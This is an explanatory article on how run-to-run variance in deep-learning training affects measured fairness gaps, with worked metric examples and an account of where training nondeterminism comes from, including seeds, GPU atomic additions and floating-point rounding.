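# Run-to-run variance in measurements of algorithmic fairness, and the non-determinism of deep-learning training behind it

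## Fairness gaps, training runs and the kinds of variance

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions affect different groups of people unequally, for instance whether a lending model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. To measure this, researchers usually train a model, run it on people whose true outcomes they know, and compare the rate of some decision or error between groups. The difference between the rates is the fairness gap, and a gap of 0 means parity.

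A fairness score describes one trained model, and training involves chance. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained a face classifier repeatedly on the same data, with the same settings, software, hardware and random seed. One of the resulting models scored 17.9% on a measure of unequal treatment and another scored 20.4%. Under a limit of 20%, a threshold that has figured in a US legal case, the first model passes and the second fails. How much a single score can be relied on depends on how far such scores vary between runs, and why.

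### Measuring a gap

Most of this research concerns binary classification, in which a model receives a person's features (income, past debts, the pixels of a photograph) and returns one of two predictions. $\hat{Y}=1$ denotes the positive prediction, such as approving a loan, and $Y$ denotes what happened, with $Y=1$ if the person repaid. A protected attribute is a characteristic such as sex or race that should not count against anyone, and people who share a value of it form a protected group. As Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, hiding the attribute from the model does little to prevent unfair predictions, because other features can stand in for it.

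A false positive occurs when the model approves someone who defaults, and a false negative occurs when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with $Y=0$ whom the model approves. The false negative rate is the share of people with $Y=1$ whom it refuses. Many papers instead report the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 minus the false negative rate.

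Suppose a bank tries out a model on 1,000 past borrowers from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 500 | 100 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 400 | 70 |
| Defaulted | 300 | 100 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 60 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% |

**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates. The gap is

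$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)| = 57.5 - 42.5 = 15 \text{ points.}$$

Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could equalise approval rates by approving good risks in one group and bad risks in the other. Requiring equal rates also penalises accuracy, because a model that approved exactly the borrowers who repaid, 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B, would still show a gap of 12.5 points.

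**Disparate impact** divides the lower of the same two approval rates by the higher, which gives 42.5 / 57.5 = 0.74. The "80% rule" of US discrimination law sets a minimum of 0.8. Qian and colleagues subtract the ratio from 1 so that 0 again means parity, which gives 26% here against a limit of 20%. Eight more approvals in group B, out of a thousand decisions, would lower the score to 19%, which is within the limit.

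**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, looks only at people who deserved the good outcome and requires equal true positive rates:

$$|\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B| = 80 - 70 = 10 \text{ points.}$$

Their stricter condition, equalized odds, requires the false positive rates to match as well. **Average odds** turns that condition into a single number:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B| + |\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B|\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 5) = 7.5 \text{ points.}$$

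Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) use this version in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. The software toolkit described in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) averages the signed differences instead. If a model's true positive rate is 10 points lower for group B and its false positive rate is 10 points higher, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 10. Two papers that report "average odds" can therefore be reporting different quantities.

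### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. A training run starts by drawing initial weights at random; if they all started out equal, the network's units would all learn the same thing. The software then shuffles the training examples and cuts them into batches. For each batch it computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the current predictions are, and the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. It moves the weights a small step the other way:

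$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \, \nabla L_k(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weights before update $k$, $L_k$ is the loss on that batch, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, after which the software reshuffles the data and starts the next one. The main experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) used batches of 500 from the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The longest runs lasted 64 epochs, or 6,400 updates. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a small difference early in a run can carry through to the end.

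The random numbers used in training come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, the program draws the same initial weights and shuffles the data in the same way. Ganesh and colleagues explain that the order still changes from epoch to epoch, but epoch 57 of one run uses the same order as epoch 57 of another run with the same seed.

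Fixed-seed runs repeat a training procedure with the same data, settings, software, hardware and seed, but they can still produce different models. This is because graphics processors can add up long lists of numbers in a different order from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding error.

### One gap, four arguments

It helps to write the measured gap as a function of the things that can move it:

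$$G(D, s, u, T)$$

$D$ is the training data, $s$ is the seed, $u$ is the numerical noise that no seed controls, and $T$ is the test set, the examples on which researchers measure the finished model. The model depends on $D$, $s$ and $u$, but not on $T$. The training recipe, which includes the network's design, the learning rate and the number of epochs, stays fixed. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) describe benchmark scores in much the same way, but they combine all sources of randomness except the data into a single variable.

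Experiments on fairness differ mainly in which argument they let vary. Qian and colleagues held $D$, $s$ and $T$ fixed and let only $u$ vary. Ganesh and colleagues held $D$ and $T$ fixed and gave initial weights and shuffling separate seeds, so that they could change either alone. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, resampled $D$. Researchers cannot set $u$ as they set a seed, and it also varies when they change $s$. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, retrained a speech recogniser under six seeds without forcing deterministic computation, and they acknowledge that some of the spread they attribute to the seed may be numerical.

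Many studies have only one dataset and hold $D$ fixed. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, makes the cost visible. For a given test set,

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid D)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}[G \mid D]\right)$$

The quantity $\operatorname{Var}(G \mid D)$ is the run-to-run variance on one training set, and the formula averages it over all the training sets one might have collected. The quantity $\operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}[G \mid D])$ measures how much the average gap varies from one training set to another. Retraining on a single dataset can estimate the run-to-run variance for that dataset but not the variation between datasets, however many runs are made.

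Suppose three equally likely training samples would give average gaps of 4, 8 and 12 points, and retraining on any one of them gives results with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who has the first sample will report a gap of about 4, give or take 1. The standard deviation of the whole procedure, including the draw of the sample, is $\sqrt{1 + 10.7}$, or about 3.4 points.

The size of the omitted part in practice is harder to determine. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) randomised one source of variation at a time, 200 times each, on five deep-learning tasks. Resampling the data changed measured performance the most. Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as varying the data order. But resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples,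 and on the classification tasks a simple model of test-set noise alone predicted a spread close to the one they observed. Their figures also concern performance measures such as accuracy, and fairness gaps may behave differently. Adding the separate contributions would not give the total variance either, because the sources interact. For example, a seed that does well on one training sample may do badly on another.

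### Two meanings of bias, and several of variance

People ordinarily call a model biased if it treats some group worse. In statistics, bias is systematic error, the distance between a training procedure's typical prediction over many repetitions and the best possible prediction. Cooper and colleagues start from the textbook division of error into noise (outcomes that no model could have predicted), statistical bias, and variance, by which they mean disagreement among models trained on different samples.

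Social bias and statistical bias can easily occur without each other. A procedure with no statistical bias can still make more mistakes about one group if its predictions for that group vary more. A procedure that makes the same large systematic error for everyone has a large statistical bias but no fairness gap. Qian and colleagues use "bias metrics" to mean measures of social bias.

Strictly, variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the fairness gap. Qian and colleagues also use "fairness variance" for the range, the highest score minus the lowest across 16 runs. The range tends to widen with more runs, so ranges from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

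### Training variance and test-set noise

Even if a bank trained only one model, its measured gap would be uncertain because of test-set noise: another thousand borrowers would have given different counts. Bouthillier and colleagues model this noise for accuracy with a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads in a series of coin flips, and the same arithmetic works for a true positive rate. In the example above, group B's 70% was measured on 100 people and group A's 80% on 500. The equal opportunity gap of 10 points therefore has a standard error of about 4.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 19.6 points.

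Training variance is the spread across models from repeated runs. An error bar from testing one model doesn't include it. Ginjala and colleagues measured training variance and test-sampling uncertainty separately and never pooled them. On Black speakers, the group their system served worst, the word error rate differed by 4.68 points between the best and worst of six seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single run, from resampling the test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a 95% interval spans 3.9.

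One might think that using the same test set for every run takes $T$ out of the picture. It does not quite. Consider an error rate over $n$ test examples, and let $e_i$ be 1 if a model gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Across repeated runs,

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(e_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j} \operatorname{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

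If the outcomes on borderline examples vary independently from run to run, the covariances are zero and the spread shrinks as the test set grows. But a seed that makes a model worse on many examples together produces positive covariances, which remain however large the test set is.

Jordan found that test accuracy in ordinary image classification varied between runs almost exactly as much as it would if errors on different images were independent. Across 60,000 runs of the 64-epoch recipe, the standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, compared with 0.145 for independent errors. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the whole population of images, rather than the 10,000 in the test set, varied by only 0.033 points. Runs that scored high on one half of the test set did barely better than average on the other half. Jordan also proved that the variance observed on a test set is, on average,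 larger than the variance in true accuracy.

That is a serious objection to reading every difference between runs as a difference in quality, but Jordan reports two exceptions: unstable training, as when researchers adapt the large version of the language model BERT to a small task, and a test population unlike the training data. The second applies to Ginjala and colleagues, who trained on audiobook recordings and tested on speech from other collections. When they enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the resampling interval narrowed ninefold, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.273 to 1.219. Their measure was the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's. This ratio rose and fell closely with overall accuracy, so the result is better evidence of lasting differences between models than of differences in how they treat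 groups.

### The benchmark datasets

COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. CelebA contains celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling"; Ganesh and colleagues used perceived gender as its protected attribute. Adult has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) criticise that cut-off because it lay at the 88th percentile of income among Black Americans and the 89th among women, which leaves few positive cases in either group for computing a true positive rate. They built Folktables to replace Adult with a set of prediction tasks from the much larger American Community Survey. Its income task alone has 1,664,500 data points in the 2018 national sample.

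## Why fairness research measured one model at a time

Studies that use these datasets usually treat fairness as an optimisation problem. From a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, such as every possible setting of a network's weights, the researcher wants the one that makes the fewest errors while keeping the fairness gap within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \text{err}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(h) \le \varepsilon$$

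Here $\text{err}(h)$ is the share of people whom classifier $h$ gets wrong and $\Delta(h)$ is its fairness gap, both over the whole population.

None of this involves the seed $s$ or the numerical noise $u$. Computing $\Delta(h)$ requires $h$'s predictions but no information about the training run behind them. Since nobody has data on the whole population, researchers use a training set $D$ instead, and the best classifier then depends on which $D$ they collected, but still not on $s$ or $u$.

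For some kinds of model this is harmless. Logistic regression, which adds up a person's features with a weight on each, has a single best setting of the weights once a small penalty discourages large ones. A good solver finds it from any starting point. A neural network's loss has a great many low points, and $s$ and $u$ affect which of them a run ends up near. What the researcher gets is

$$h = \mathcal{A}(D, s, u)$$

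where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure. The constraint can then hold on one run and fail on the next, as it did under the 20% limit for the face classifier that Qian and colleagues retrained.

Some researchers explicitly hold the model fixed. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, "view the model as a fixed channel" and look for a change to each group's inputs that would make the model's outputs match across groups. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) also starts from a fixed classifier. This approach is sensible when nobody intends to retrain the model, but the repair is specific to that model.

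Experiments often involved a few models rather than one. Cooper and colleagues describe the common practice as cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the data into parts, leaves out each part in turn, and trains a model on the rest. The researcher then often selects one of these models. Cooper and colleagues object that when models vary a lot, estimates from cross-validation do too.

### Stating the problem for a learning process

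As an alternative, Cooper and colleagues propose studying $\mu$, the distribution of models that a learning process can produce. They define $\mu$ by training on different samples from the same population, and deliberately exclude other sources of randomness. The definition extends easily to the distribution of $\mathcal{A}(D, s, u)$ when all three arguments vary.

It is less obvious what a limit on the gap should then mean. Let $d(h)$ be the signed gap, for instance group A's true positive rate minus group B's. There are at least three options:

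| Quantity to limit | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between average rates | $\lvert\mathbb{E}_\mu[d(h)]\rvert$ | Average each group's rate over all models, then compare the groups |
| Average gap | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\lvert d(h)\rvert]$ | Measure each model's gap, then average |
| Failure rate | $P_\mu(\lvert d(h)\rvert > \varepsilon)$ | The chance that a single run breaks the limit |

Suppose half of all runs favour group A by 10 points and the other half favour group B by 10. If each group's rate is averaged across runs, the gap between the two averages is 0. The average size of the gap within a run is 10 points, and every run fails a 5-point limit. The gap between average rates can never exceed the average gap within runs, because averaging the rates lets gaps in opposite directions cancel.

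Cooper and colleagues define a group's error rate as an average over $\mu$, so their baseline figures are gaps between average rates. They point out that any individual model may not match the figure they report, and possibly none does. The figure describes what applicants would face if a bank picked a model at random for each of them. A bank that trains one model and keeps it should care more about the failure rate.

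### How often researchers repeated their runs

Most of the evidence comes from two surveys by overlapping teams. In February 2020, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, emailed 19,333 people who had contributed code to public deep-learning projects. After defining their terms, they asked whether fixed-seed runs should be deterministic. Of the 901 who gave valid replies, 63.4% were unaware of implementation noise, which can make such runs differ, and another 20.4% were unsure about it (83.8% together). Years of experience with deep learning made almost no difference (the correlation was 0.03). When asked about deep learning in general, without mention of a fixed seed, 31.9% were unaware of any variance and 21.8% were unsure.

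Fewer than one in twenty of the people they emailed gave a valid reply, so the percentages may not hold for the profession. The 83.8% also needs care because "maybe" is a defensible answer. Whether fixed-seed runs differ depends on the operations a network uses and on the software settings. The 63.4% is clearer evidence of a mistaken belief. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, accuracy differed by up to 2.9 percentage points between fixed-seed runs, but only 10.4% of respondents had expected a difference of 2 points or more.

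The same team then checked how often published studies repeated identical runs. They randomly sampled 454 of 1,152 papers accepted for oral presentation at recent conferences in software engineering, AI and computer systems, and found 225 that trained deep-learning models. Only 19.5% of these (±3 points) used repeated identical runs. The share was 18.7% at the AI conferences. In 33 of the papers, researchers reported an improvement of less than 2.9 points using a network that Pham and colleagues had tested. Twenty-three of those 33 did not report repeated runs, so the improvements may have been luck.

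Qian and colleagues made a similar count for fairness. They searched the titles of 24,186 papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2016 and 2020, and found 274 on fairness, of which 32 concerned deep learning. Eleven of the 32, or 34.4%, used repeated runs. This is weak evidence that fairness researchers were more careful than their colleagues, because the share would have been 18.75% if five fewer papers had used repeated runs. The literature was also very new. Two of the papers dated from 2017 and 17 from 2020.

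More recent papers show a change in what reviewers ask for. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) includes a checklist that tells authors to state which factors their error bars capture, such as the train/test split, the initialisation or the overall run. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports means and variances over ten seeds on Adult and COMPAS and five on data from the American Community Survey. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) reports standard deviations from repeated experiments, though its checklist answer does not specify what changed between repetitions.

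These individual examples cannot show how common the practice has become, but they do show that "error bars" can mean several things. A standard deviation over data splits combines the effects of changing $D$ and $T$ with any effect of the seed, while a standard deviation over seeds on one split excludes variation from $D$ and $T$. Five runs also estimate the spread only roughly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

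*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) shows how the habit of reporting single scores can persist. It has error bars in its plots but not in its tables, because the papers on competing approaches had not reported any. A researcher who compares a new method with published single scores would have to rerun the other methods' code to get standard deviations for comparison.

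### Why the variance went unnoticed

One reason is that overall accuracy can look stable across runs even when accuracy within each group changes. In the lending example, group A has 800 borrowers and group B has 200. If a second run classifies eight more people correctly in A and eight fewer in B, overall accuracy stays the same. But accuracy rises by 1 percentage point in A and falls by 4 in B, so the accuracy gap changes by 5 points.

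In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021), Forde, Cooper and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same settings, so changing the seed changed only the data order. They scored overall performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Across the 50 models, AUC varied by at most 0.023 for any condition, but the difference between men's and women's true positive rates varied by 22.6 percentage points for one condition.

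The contrast is somewhat starker than it should be. The true positive rate, unlike AUC, depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction, and Forde and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each model. Their groups could also be small. They kept conditions with just over 50 test examples for each sex, where one changed prediction moves a group's rate by about 2 percentage points. Still, a developer who looked only at AUC would have considered the 50 models interchangeable.

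Developers tend to look at overall performance first. Forde and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to pick the fairest of three hypothetical skin-cancer detectors. Most picked the one with the highest overall accuracy, 94%, although it was right for 99% of men and 89% of women. Another detector was right for 86% of both.

Computing time can explain only part of why fairness research measured one model at a time. Some models do take long to train. Qian and colleagues spent 7,117 hours training 432 models, or about 16 hours each, and Ganesh and colleagues looked for a faster substitute for repeated runs. But Cooper and colleagues trained several million small models on the standard fairness datasets in about 10 hours of computing. Researchers who worked with such models could easily have done a hundred runs, yet according to Cooper and colleagues, most of them also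 examined individual models.

Many people also seem to have thought that fixing the seed dealt with the problem. The survey by Pham and colleagues supports this impression, at least for implementation noise. A more basic mistake is to confuse getting the same answer twice with getting a typical answer. If software removed every trace of $u$, seed 42 might always lead to a gap of 4 points, but seed 43 might still lead to a gap of 9. Anyone could reproduce the 4-point gap, but they would learn very little about the method from it.

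Cooper and colleagues put much of the blame on fairness researchers' preference for new theory and new problem formulations over experiments. They argue that the role of variance would probably have surfaced long ago if the balance had been more even. When they tried to reproduce well-known theoretical papers, the code was almost always unavailable. Qian and colleagues similarly found that only four of the 32 papers they examined came with a working replication package. This is good evidence that replication was difficult, but weaker evidence that a preference for theory was the cause, since researchers in experimental fields also fail to share code.

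### Who noticed first

In the 2024 dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper credits the paper by Forde and colleagues, which Cooper co-wrote, as "one of the first (if not the first)" to note that formulations of fairness overlook variance. The paper places the problem in model selection, the choice among finished models, which it treats as coming after problem formulation. The credit therefore depends partly on Cooper's later interpretation of the paper.

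The idea that variance matters for fairness was in print by the end of 2018. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that Chen, Johansson and Sontag had split each group's error into noise, statistical bias and variance that year, though without measuring the variance directly. Qian and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of mitigation methods across data splits and a 2020 study that varied both splits and seeds. In 2021, Forde and colleagues added evidence from real medical images that reshuffling the training data could change the fairness gap while overall performance barely moved. Qian and colleagues, whose paper came out later that year, claim priority only for studying how software implementation affects fairness in deep learning.

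### The objection that only one model is deployed

A bank uses one model at a time. A rejected applicant's complaint is about that model, not about others the bank might have trained but never used. On this view, variance between training runs is a curiosity, and the bank should test the model it has on as many people as possible.

Measuring one model is largely the right approach when auditing a model already in use. Its seed and rounding errors are already fixed, so the remaining uncertainty about the gap comes from the finite test set. But readers of a research paper on a mitigation method want to know what the method tends to do, because they will train their own models, usually on other data. A bank that retrains its model every few months also needs to know this, because each new version is another draw from $\mu$.

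Variance also matters before deployment, when a developer may have several candidate models. Qian and colleagues suggest using it to train repeatedly and keep the fairest model, provided that the developer then tests that model properly. The lowest of 16 measured gaps is partly the result of luck with the test set, so the chosen model will tend to show a larger gap on new people. Reporting only that model would also hide how often the training procedure failed.

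Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) make a legal argument against the objection in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*. They start from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's observation that an algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same inputs. They accept that this is true of a finished model, but reply that the procedure that produced the model is not consistent in this way, and that the fairness of the procedure is also in question.

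Cooper, Frankle and De Sa imagine a lender whose training procedure could give each applicant a range of credit scores, depending on the run. For two applicants, the ranges overlap. Some possible models rate one applicant clearly above the other, while others give them indistinguishable scores. The lender's choice of model fixes their scores, but that choice may have had nothing to do with either applicant. If the lender happens to pick an unusually unfair model, more people receive unfair decisions. The researchers regard this as a matter of due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure.

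Judges and loan officers are inconsistent too. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa agree that judges differ, but argue that the law treats contradictory results as failures and has ways of correcting them. Officials have to explain their decisions and can face cross-examination. A lender can't fully explain a model's decision in the same way. If a different shuffle of the training data would have reversed a refusal, the lender can describe what the model did, but can't give a reason for using that shuffle.

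Cooper, Frankle and De Sa argue, disputably, that noise from software and hardware is not "stochastic", a word they reserve for randomness that probability theory can describe. Qian and colleagues treat 16 fixed-seed runs as a sample from a distribution and apply ordinary statistical tests to them. That seems reasonable for drawing conclusions about further runs on the same machine with the same software. But the tests don't guarantee anything about a different graphics card or a new version of a library, which is closer to what worries Cooper, Frankle and De Sa.

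They propose studying distributions in addition to individual decisions, and do not suggest that courts should stop asking what the deployed model did to a particular person. They also do not say how much variation a court should tolerate. They ask machine-learning researchers to develop training methods whose results vary less from run to run, and legal scholars to work out how this variation bears on an individual's claim.

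## Where the randomness in training comes from

Pham and colleagues divide the causes of variation in training into two kinds. Algorithmic noise is randomness that developers add deliberately because it tends to produce better models. Implementation noise is a by-product of making the computation fast. A seed controls algorithmic noise but generally not implementation noise, so in the notation $G(D, s, u, T)$ the two kinds correspond roughly to $s$ and $u$. Coakley and Gundersen (2026) still use this division in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*.

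| Source | Kind of noise | When it acts | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Algorithmic | Once, before the first update | Yes |
| Data order | Both | Every epoch | Yes |
| Augmentation | Algorithmic | Each time the program loads an example | Yes |
| Dropout | Algorithmic | Every update | Yes |
| Parallel data loading | Implementation | While the program assembles batches | No |
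| Choice of GPU routine | Implementation | The first time an operation runs | No |
| Parallel additions | Implementation | Every update, mostly while computing gradients | No |

### Algorithmic noise

A program often draws the **initial weights** from a normal distribution with mean zero. Summers and Dinneen (2021) explain in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that the variance depends on how many inputs the layer has. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* that this scaling is usually meant to keep the signals inside the network within a narrow range at the start of training. The draw happens once, and a run that starts from pre-trained weights skips it except for any new layers.

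**Data order** matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. For example, a model might have a single weight $w$, starting at 0, and two training examples. Example A has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and pulls the weight towards 1. Example B has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$ and pulls it towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per batch, A followed by B takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while B followed by A ends at 0.25. Developers shuffle the data anyway because if all the cats came before all the dogs, the model would quickly overfit to cats.

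**Augmentation** alters training examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping a photograph or distorting its colours. Flipping a photograph of a face doesn't change what it shows, and a model trained on both versions should rely less on left-right orientation. Since the program makes a new alteration each time it loads an example, the model trains on a slightly different dataset in every epoch.

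**Dropout** sets a random part of a layer's input to zero at each update, which helps prevent overfitting. Developers switch it off when training ends, so it affects which model they get but doesn't make the finished model's predictions random.

Fixing "the seed" usually means fixing several. Pham and colleagues set four: two in Python, one in the numerical library NumPy and one in the deep-learning library TensorFlow. According to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism*, some newer NumPy generators are unaffected by NumPy's global seed. A program that uses one can therefore draw different numbers in each run even when the researcher thinks everything is fixed. Using one generator for every purpose causes a different problem. Adding a dropout layer then uses up numbers that would have gone to shuffling the data, so the same seed gives a different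 data order.

The same seed can also give different random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, the thread that draws a given number depends on how the software divides the work. Donaghy and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to replay any step of their language model's training on other machines, so they computed each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

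### The train/test split

Many programs also split the data into training and test sets at random, sometimes with the same seed as everything else. The split determines which people the model learns from and which people researchers test it on, so it changes $D$ and $T$ rather than adding noise to training. It would affect results even for logistic regression, which has no training noise. Coakley and Gundersen list it among the data-related factors.

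When one seed controls both the split and the training, running a script with seeds 1 to 10 changes $D$, $T$ and $s$ together. Scripts often also set aside validation data to decide which epoch's model to keep, and a new split can then change that decision too.

### Why the order of additions matters

Neural networks mostly use numbers stored in 32 bits or fewer. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and the computer rounds the result of every addition to the nearest number it can store. Just above 1, neighboring 32-bit numbers are $2^{-23}$ apart, or about 0.00000012.

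Let $a = 1$ and $b = c = 0.00000005$. Adding $b$ to $a$ moves the total by less than half a step, so the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens with $c$. But if $b$ and $c$ come together first, they make 0.0000001, which is more than half a step, and the total rounds up:

$$(a+b)+c = 1 \qquad\qquad a+(b+c) = 1.00000012$$

The exact answer is 1.0000001, so both are slightly wrong.

Now suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three examples' contributions to the gradient for one weight. The weight is currently 0.25 and the learning rate is 0.125. The two orders of addition lead to different new weights:

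$$0.25 - 0.125 \times 1 = 0.125$$

$$0.25 - 0.125 \times 1.00000012 = 0.124999985$$

Sometimes the difference disappears. If the weight had started at 2, both orders would have given exactly 1.875, because 32-bit numbers of that size are too far apart to represent it. But a large network has millions of weights and goes through thousands of updates, so some differences survive. The difference above is about thirty times the change that Summers and Dinneen made to a single weight. Their change made finished models vary nearly as much as all other sources of randomness combined did.

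Rounding causes larger errors when large numbers cancel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. In another example from the article, eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produce 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders. Gradients involve similar cancellation when some examples push a weight up and others push it down.

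Large models often use 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. In the common bfloat16 format, the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, a gap 65,536 times as large as in 32-bit format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares sums in the two formats and recommends attention to precision for this reason, though its experiments cover the use of trained models, not their training. Software can reduce rounding error by keeping running totals in 32 bits. PyTorch, another widely used deep-learning library, does this by default in one of its standard routines, even when the inputs are 16-bit, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026).

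### Why the order changes between runs

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and many of them may need to add to the same total. An easy way to program this is to use **atomic additions**. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is included, but it adds them in the order they arrive, which depends on small differences in timing. In the talk *Determinism in Deep Learning*, NVIDIA engineer Riach (2019) traced most of the variation in one image model to atomic additions in the backward pass, the part of each update that computes gradients. The gradient for a single weight in such a network is a sum of contributions from many positions in every image of the batch.

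Parallelism alone does not make GPUs non-deterministic, though people often give it as the reason. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results. NVIDIA describes how this can work. Threads combine their partial sums in a fixed tree, so the same numbers are always added in the same order, no matter which thread finishes first. According to Thinking Machines, a language model typically needs no atomic additions to compute its predictions. The main exception in training is the backward pass of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to others in the text. In three of PyTorch's four attention routines, the backward pass is non-deterministic by default.

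Training can vary more between runs on a CPU than on a GPU. Riach trained a small test model five times on each, without any precautions against non-determinism. The final losses agreed to seven decimal places on the GPU but ranged from 6.167 to 6.336 on the CPU, where the variation stopped only when Riach restricted the program to a single thread.

**Automatic selection of GPU routines** can make rounding differ between runs. NVIDIA's cuDNN library contains several routines for the same operation, such as a convolution, which passes a small filter over an image. When a program first needs a convolution of a particular size, it can time the candidates and use the fastest one for the rest of the run. If two are about equally fast, background activity on the machine can affect which one is chosen. Each routine may group its additions differently, so the choice can change the rounding throughout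 the run. In the TensorFlow versions that Pham and colleagues tested, this timing was on by default; PyTorch's documentation describes it as optional.

**Parallel data loading** can change the order of the training examples, which is a much bigger change than a difference in rounding. Preparing images takes time, so several processes do it at once to keep the GPU supplied. If the program takes examples in the order in which they become ready, one slow read from disk can push an example into a later batch, even though the seed fixed the planned order.

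Pham and colleagues warn that loading data with more than one process changes its order even with a fixed seed, but this is no longer true of all software. The PyTorch loader reproduced in PyHealth's *Source code for torch.utils.data.dataloader* returns batches in order by default, whichever process finishes first. TensorFlow still warns about parallel loading unless the user turns on determinism. Its dataset library can also shuffle the files it reads, and keeping the same order every time requires extra settings. TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism* shows one read of the ImageNet photographs starting with example 568,017 and the next with 43,790.

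Some causes are harder to find. After fixing the obvious ones, Riach still saw differences roughly every 10 steps from one operation and every 100 steps from a software setting. Another kind of difference appeared in random places every few thousand steps and went away after a graphics driver update.

Changing the hardware can change the results even when timing has no effect. A chip can compute $a \times b + c$ in one step and round once, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. As Donaghy and colleagues point out, a computation can therefore repeat exactly on one machine but give a different answer on another. These differences don't add to the spread of fixed-seed runs, which all use the same hardware, but they can prevent another laboratory from reproducing a fairness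 score exactly.

### Why data order is both kinds of noise

In the example with one weight and two training examples, the order mattered because each training example had its own update. Their gradients at $w = 0$ are −1 and 1, so if both are in the same batch, the gradients cancel and the weight stays at 0 whichever comes first. When a single batch contains the whole dataset, shuffling has no effect on the gradient in exact arithmetic.

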